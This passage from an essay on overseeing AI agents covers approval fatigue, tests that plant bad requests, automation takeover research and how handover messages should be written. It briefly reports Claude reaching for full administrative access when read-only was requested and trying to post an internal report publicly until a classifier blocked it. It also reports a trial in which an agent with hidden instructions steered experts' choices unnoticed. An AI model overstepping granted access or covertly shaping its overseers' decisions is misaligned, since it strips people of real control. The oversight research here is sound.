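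Zhang and Zhang prove that the ceiling holds under certain assumptions, including that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every action that matters. The monitor estimates an action's possible effects and allows the action only if they all fall within P. The proof also assumes that the estimate includes every actual effect, so those effects fall within P, which is within B. This assumption fails if, for example, the hotel charges the card for a service that the monitor didn't know about.

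The ceiling limits how much damage a misleading record can do, but it doesn't make the record a better predictor of how the agent will handle hard tasks. If the agent can produce its own evidence, Zhang and Zhang say, the user should assume that it might obtain everything up to B. To rely on a lower limit, the user needs evidence of a kind the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a new approval from a person. The company also has to set the ceiling at the start, when it knows least about the agent. A 400-euro ceiling protects the company from a 4,000-euro mistake, but it stops a reliable agent from booking a 450-euro flight when no cheaper seat is left.

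## How people respond when a decision is passed to them

An agent with a 400-euro limit that finds no flight under 450 euros has to ask someone to approve the higher price. Asking is worthwhile only if that person notices the question, understands it and decides better than the agent would have. Most of the data on whether people do this comes from programming agents, which ask their users for permission many times a day.

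### How often people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Giri and Raina studied one week of interactive terminal sessions with Amazon's Kiro. They found that Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions and that users approved 97.1% of the requests. This amounts to 158 requests and four or five refusals per 1,000 actions.

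Anthropic blames such high rates partly on approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request was sound. The share of requests that users reject depends on three things:

rejection rate = b × c + (1 − b) × r

Here b is the share of requests that are bad, c is the share of bad requests that users catch, and r is the share of sound requests that they reject anyway, perhaps because they would prefer another approach. Very different users can produce the same 3%:

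| User | Bad requests (b) | Bad requests caught (c) | Sound requests rejected (r) | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Misses most dangers | 10% | 30% | 0% | 3% |
| Catches nothing but is fussy about methods | 1% | 0% | 3% | 3% |

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, a much higher rate than for other prompts, so they don't simply accept whatever appears on the screen. The difference doesn't prove that they neglect the other prompts, because they care more about what a plan covers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. When users approve or reject a single command, they are judging the part of the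 work they had mostly left to Claude.

Many users turn off approval prompts. In Kiro's week of data, 13.4% of sessions started with approvals switched off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Asking too often can therefore widen an agent's autonomy, because a user tired of approving test runs may also turn off the prompt that would have appeared before the agent deleted a database.

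### Telling attention from habit

Planting a bad request measures c directly. The paid testers in Anthropic's study, described earlier, rejected a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. If real users caught the same share of bad requests and never rejected a sound one, 22% of Claude's requests would have to be bad to produce a 3% rejection rate. That is hard to believe, so most real rejections probably have other causes, and the approval rate is a poor guide to how many dangers people catch.

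The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, although the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may also have been those who clicked faster. Fatigue can't explain why they missed five out of six dangerous commands near the start. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A designer can help a tired reviewer by asking fewer questions, but that doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell what a command does.

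To show that people can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, their catch rate also has to be higher than the rate at which they reject harmless commands. Anthropic doesn't report that second rate for these testers. Someone who rejected one prompt in seven at random would have caught about as many dangerous commands as they did.

Reading times would also help show whether people read the prompts. Those who do should take longer over a long, unfamiliar command than over one they have approved twenty times that day. If they take half a second over both, they are probably approving by reflex. A single quick approval proves little, since an experienced programmer can recognise a safe command at a glance. A company could combine the two methods by planting an occasional bad request, as Weber and Taneja recommend, and recording how long reviewers spend on it. It would have to do this sparingly,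 because reviewers who expect traps may read more carefully than usual.

### From approving steps to interrupting

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps than new users but stop the agent more often. According to Blockchain News, new users interrupt in about 5% of turns and experienced users in roughly 9%. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy describes this as a move from reviewing each action to intervening when needed.

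Experienced users may interrupt more often without watching more closely. Someone who approves every step can stop an unwanted action by refusing it, but without the prompts they can stop the agent only by interrupting. A turn may also contain more work when no prompts break it up, which leaves more to object to. Anthropic adds that, because the product required approval for each action by default, some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to a preference they already had.

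Interrupting also demands more of the person than answering the agent's question. When the agent asks, it chooses the moment and presents the decision. To interrupt, the user has to be watching, recognise the problem and act before the agent finishes. That can work well for a programmer who sees the agent editing the wrong file and can restore the old version. It works badly for a payment that takes a second, and an employee in a meeting with their phone off can't interrupt at all.

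The agent can make up for some of this by stopping itself. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post about the autonomy study, Claude stopped for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. The two kinds of stop catch different problems, because an agent can ask about a choice it knows is uncertain but has no reason to ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed.

### When the agent shapes the answer

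A person can give a question their full attention and still return the agent's own answer. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this in a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each specialist worked with Claude Code to estimate the effect of an advisory programme on a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

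The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to adjust for differences in levels or compare changes over time
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled
- whether to weight farms equally or by production

For each participant, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, without the participant's knowledge. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

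Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have chosen it 50% of the time by chance, so the agent's influence explains only part of that figure. If a share s of decisions followed the agent and the rest were independent of it, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86, and s is 0.72. This matches the main registered result, that the agent's preference changed the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other side.

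The agent had a fifth coin flip for the final recommendation, but its effect there was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. The agent may have influenced the recommendation mostly through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, its preferences on those four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent can therefore strongly influence a decision that its delegator has kept by shaping the steps that lead up to it. A booking agent does something similar when it ranks hotels by price instead of distance and then asks the employee to pick one.

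Herdagdelen and colleagues found that participants could later recall most of their choices correctly, and that over half credited the recommendation to themselves more than to the agent. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. People's own reports are therefore an unreliable measure of how much they relied on an agent.

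The trial had 50 participants, one task and an agent instructed to take sides, so it can't establish how often people defer in ordinary work. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but a 72-point effect is too large for the late registration to matter much. A stronger objection is that deferring did no obvious harm, since both options were defensible and the agent was good at the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without the AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% done with it, and that the AI cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65.

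Even so, asking people is less useful if they often defer to the agent. In the earlier flight example, the employee's own choice was worth 20 points and the agent's guess 12. If the employee adopted the agent's guess 72% of the time, the average answer would be worth only about 14 points, and the group would still have to wait for it.

### When the advice is wrong

An AI's wrong suggestions can evidently mislead doctors even after they have been trained to evaluate its answers. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Qazi, in which all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included this training. Each worked through six written cases with AI suggestions available. For half of the physicians, three of the suggestions contained planted errors, one of which cited a test result that the physicians had never received.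 This group averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group given only accurate advice averaged 84.9%. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

Explanations may not protect people either. In a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, also described by Bihorac, 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore it.

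People can also trust a system too little. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. Information about the patient's context did improve their performance. An agent that asks a person for a decision may therefore help more by supplying facts the person lacks than by giving its own verdict.

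Microsoft got a much better result with an agent that prepared decisions for security analysts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), analysts who judged reported phishing emails with the agent's help found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as those without it, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The agent ordered the queue by priority and explained its verdicts, and both contributed to the gain in efficiency. These analysts had many similar cases, each with a right answer, and the agent was usually a good guide. The results are compatible with those of the doctors' trials, which used deliberately bad advice. Good preparation makes people faster and more accurate, but they can do worse with a bad suggestion than with none.

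### Taking over from automation

In the studies above, people had the decision in front of them from the start, but someone who takes over from an agent partway through a task has usually been doing something else. Researchers have studied such takeovers by pilots, control-room operators and drivers for decades.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combines the results of 18 experiments. It ranks systems by degree of automation, which is higher when a system does more of a task, or when it chooses and carries out actions rather than only gathering and analysing information. When the automation worked, people using more highly automated systems generally performed better and had a lower workload. But they also had a poorer grasp of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when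 systems went from helping people analyse information to selecting actions for them.

This suggests that a designer should be careful about letting the booking agent pick the flight. If the agent lists the fares and marks those that break the travel rules, the employee still compares them and knows roughly what is available. If it picks the flight, the employee saves time on most trips but knows less about the alternatives when it picks badly. The experiments mostly used simulated operating tasks and didn't include agents that can explain their actions in words. A good explanation might restore some of the lost understanding if the person reads it.

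Driving research provides more evidence on how quickly people take over. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues analysed 129 studies. Average take-over times ranged from about 0.7 to 20 seconds, with a mean of about 2.7. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, when they had already experienced a take-over in the experiment, and when the alert used sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were slower when holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road.

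Drivers take longer to resume control when nothing forces them to hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to do so without an emergency. Even after resuming control, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering, as Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014). A designer who measured only the first response would therefore underestimate how long people need to be ready.

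### From the road to the screen

The times themselves don't apply to software tasks. A driver is already in the seat, can see the road and is returning to a skill practised over years. The employee may be in another building, and has to work out what the agent has been doing from a message on a phone. The response times that Scerri and colleagues assumed, from five minutes to an hour, covered only the wait for an answer. Understanding a decision about an unfamiliar contract or a half-finished change to a program could take much longer.

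Software has an advantage, however, because many tasks can pause. A car at 100 km/h covers about 75 metres in 2.7 seconds, whereas a half-written itinerary can usually wait until the employee is free. This advantage disappears when something outside the agent's control keeps changing, such as a fare that expires at six or a server that is failing.

Some of the factors that affect drivers probably also affect people who delegate to software agents. A programmer absorbed in another task is likely to notice a request later and need longer to understand it, and someone who has handled a few handovers before should find the next one easier. But driving studies can't establish how large these effects are for software. They also mostly test whether people can resume control of a vehicle, while a person who delegates to an agent may have to choose between options that nobody considered at the start.

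In both settings, designers deciding how long an agent should wait for a response should measure how long people take to reach a considered answer, rather than how long they take to respond at all. An approval after two seconds is recorded as a fast response, but the person may have accepted the agent's guess without evaluating it.

### What a handover has to contain

At half past four, the Vienna agent could send the employee this message: "Your trip is over budget. Approve cheaper hotel?" It is short and easy to answer, and the employee will probably tap "yes". But the employee doesn't know that the hotel is an hour from the meeting, or that the flight is only on hold. A more useful message would be:

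> **The agent needs your choice of hotel for Vienna by 5:45 pm.** The planned trip costs 470 euros, but the budget is now 400. You could take a 75-euro room an hour from the meeting, which would bring the total to 395 euros, or keep the 150-euro room nearby if Finance approves another 70 euros. The 320-euro refundable flight is on hold until 6:00, and nothing has been paid. If you don't answer by 5:45, the agent will book the flight and the 75-euro room, which can be cancelled free of charge until tomorrow.

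This message contains four things that the employee needs.

The person making the decision has to know what the options are and what each would lead to, and a technical description often isn't enough to show this. Anthropic gives an example from its own use of Claude Code, in which someone asked for read-only access to billing and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. A prompt that named only the role might have looked routine, so a useful prompt would have shown the access the person requested next to the access Claude was about to grant.

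The message also has to make clear who can approve each option. The employee can accept the distant hotel but can't authorise another 70 euros, so choosing the second option would only start a new request. If the agent is seeking the extra money, it should ask the finance office and the employee at the same time, since waiting for the employee's choice first would use up part of the remaining time.

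The hold expires at six, but the agent asks the employee for an answer by 5:45 so that it has time to make the booking. The agent also has to send the question early enough for the employee to decide. If the employee needs ten minutes to look at a map and phone the finance office, a question sent at 5:43 formally passes them the decision but leaves too little time to make it.

The employee needs to know what the agent has done, what it has left undone and what can still be reversed, especially after a failure. In another of Anthropic's examples, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and the system asked the user what to do. A user who knew only that the upload had failed might have told the agent to try another service, without realising that this could put an internal report on a public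 site.

When an agent passes a decision to someone, it should state its default, which is what it will do if nobody answers, even if that is only to keep waiting. A busy person can then decide whether the question is worth leaving a meeting for. The default must be something the agent already has permission to do, because silence from someone who hasn't read the message can't authorise buying a non-refundable ticket. Where possible, it should also be something that someone can undo.

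The order and wording matter too, given how strongly the agent influenced the analysts. According to IT之家, the researchers suggested that the agent could present the strongest case for each side, or ask for the person's view before giving its own. Asking first would at least record what the person thought, so a later change of mind would be visible. It might not prevent the change, because the analysts often switched after taking a side. Turner suggests giving the agent standing instructions to point out the choices it is making and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

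When an agent passes a decision to a user, it should also establish whether the answer applies only once or to later decisions too. After repeated blocks, Kiro returns the decision to the user with the reason for the block and offers four responses: allow once, deny once, create a rule that allows the action, or create one that denies it. The first two apply only to the current decision, while the other two change the agent's norms. If the only option were a "yes" button, neither the user nor the agent could be sure whether the approval covered later decisions. For example, an employee who accepts a distant hotel on one trip may not want one on the next.

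Finally, the agent needs confirmation that someone has agreed to make the decision. Pilots who share an aircraft's controls confirm a handover aloud, so that each knows who is flying. A message marked as delivered doesn't show that the recipient will decide. If the employee replies "I'll decide by 5:45", the agent can stop looking for someone else to ask. Until it gets such a reply, it should keep watching the deadline and preparing the default.

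The fuller message takes time to write and read, so it would be unreasonable to use one for each of the 158 questions that Kiro's users answered per 1,000 actions. Rules or an automated reviewer can settle most of those. The fuller message is for the few decisions where the person knows something the agent doesn't, or where only the person has the right to choose.
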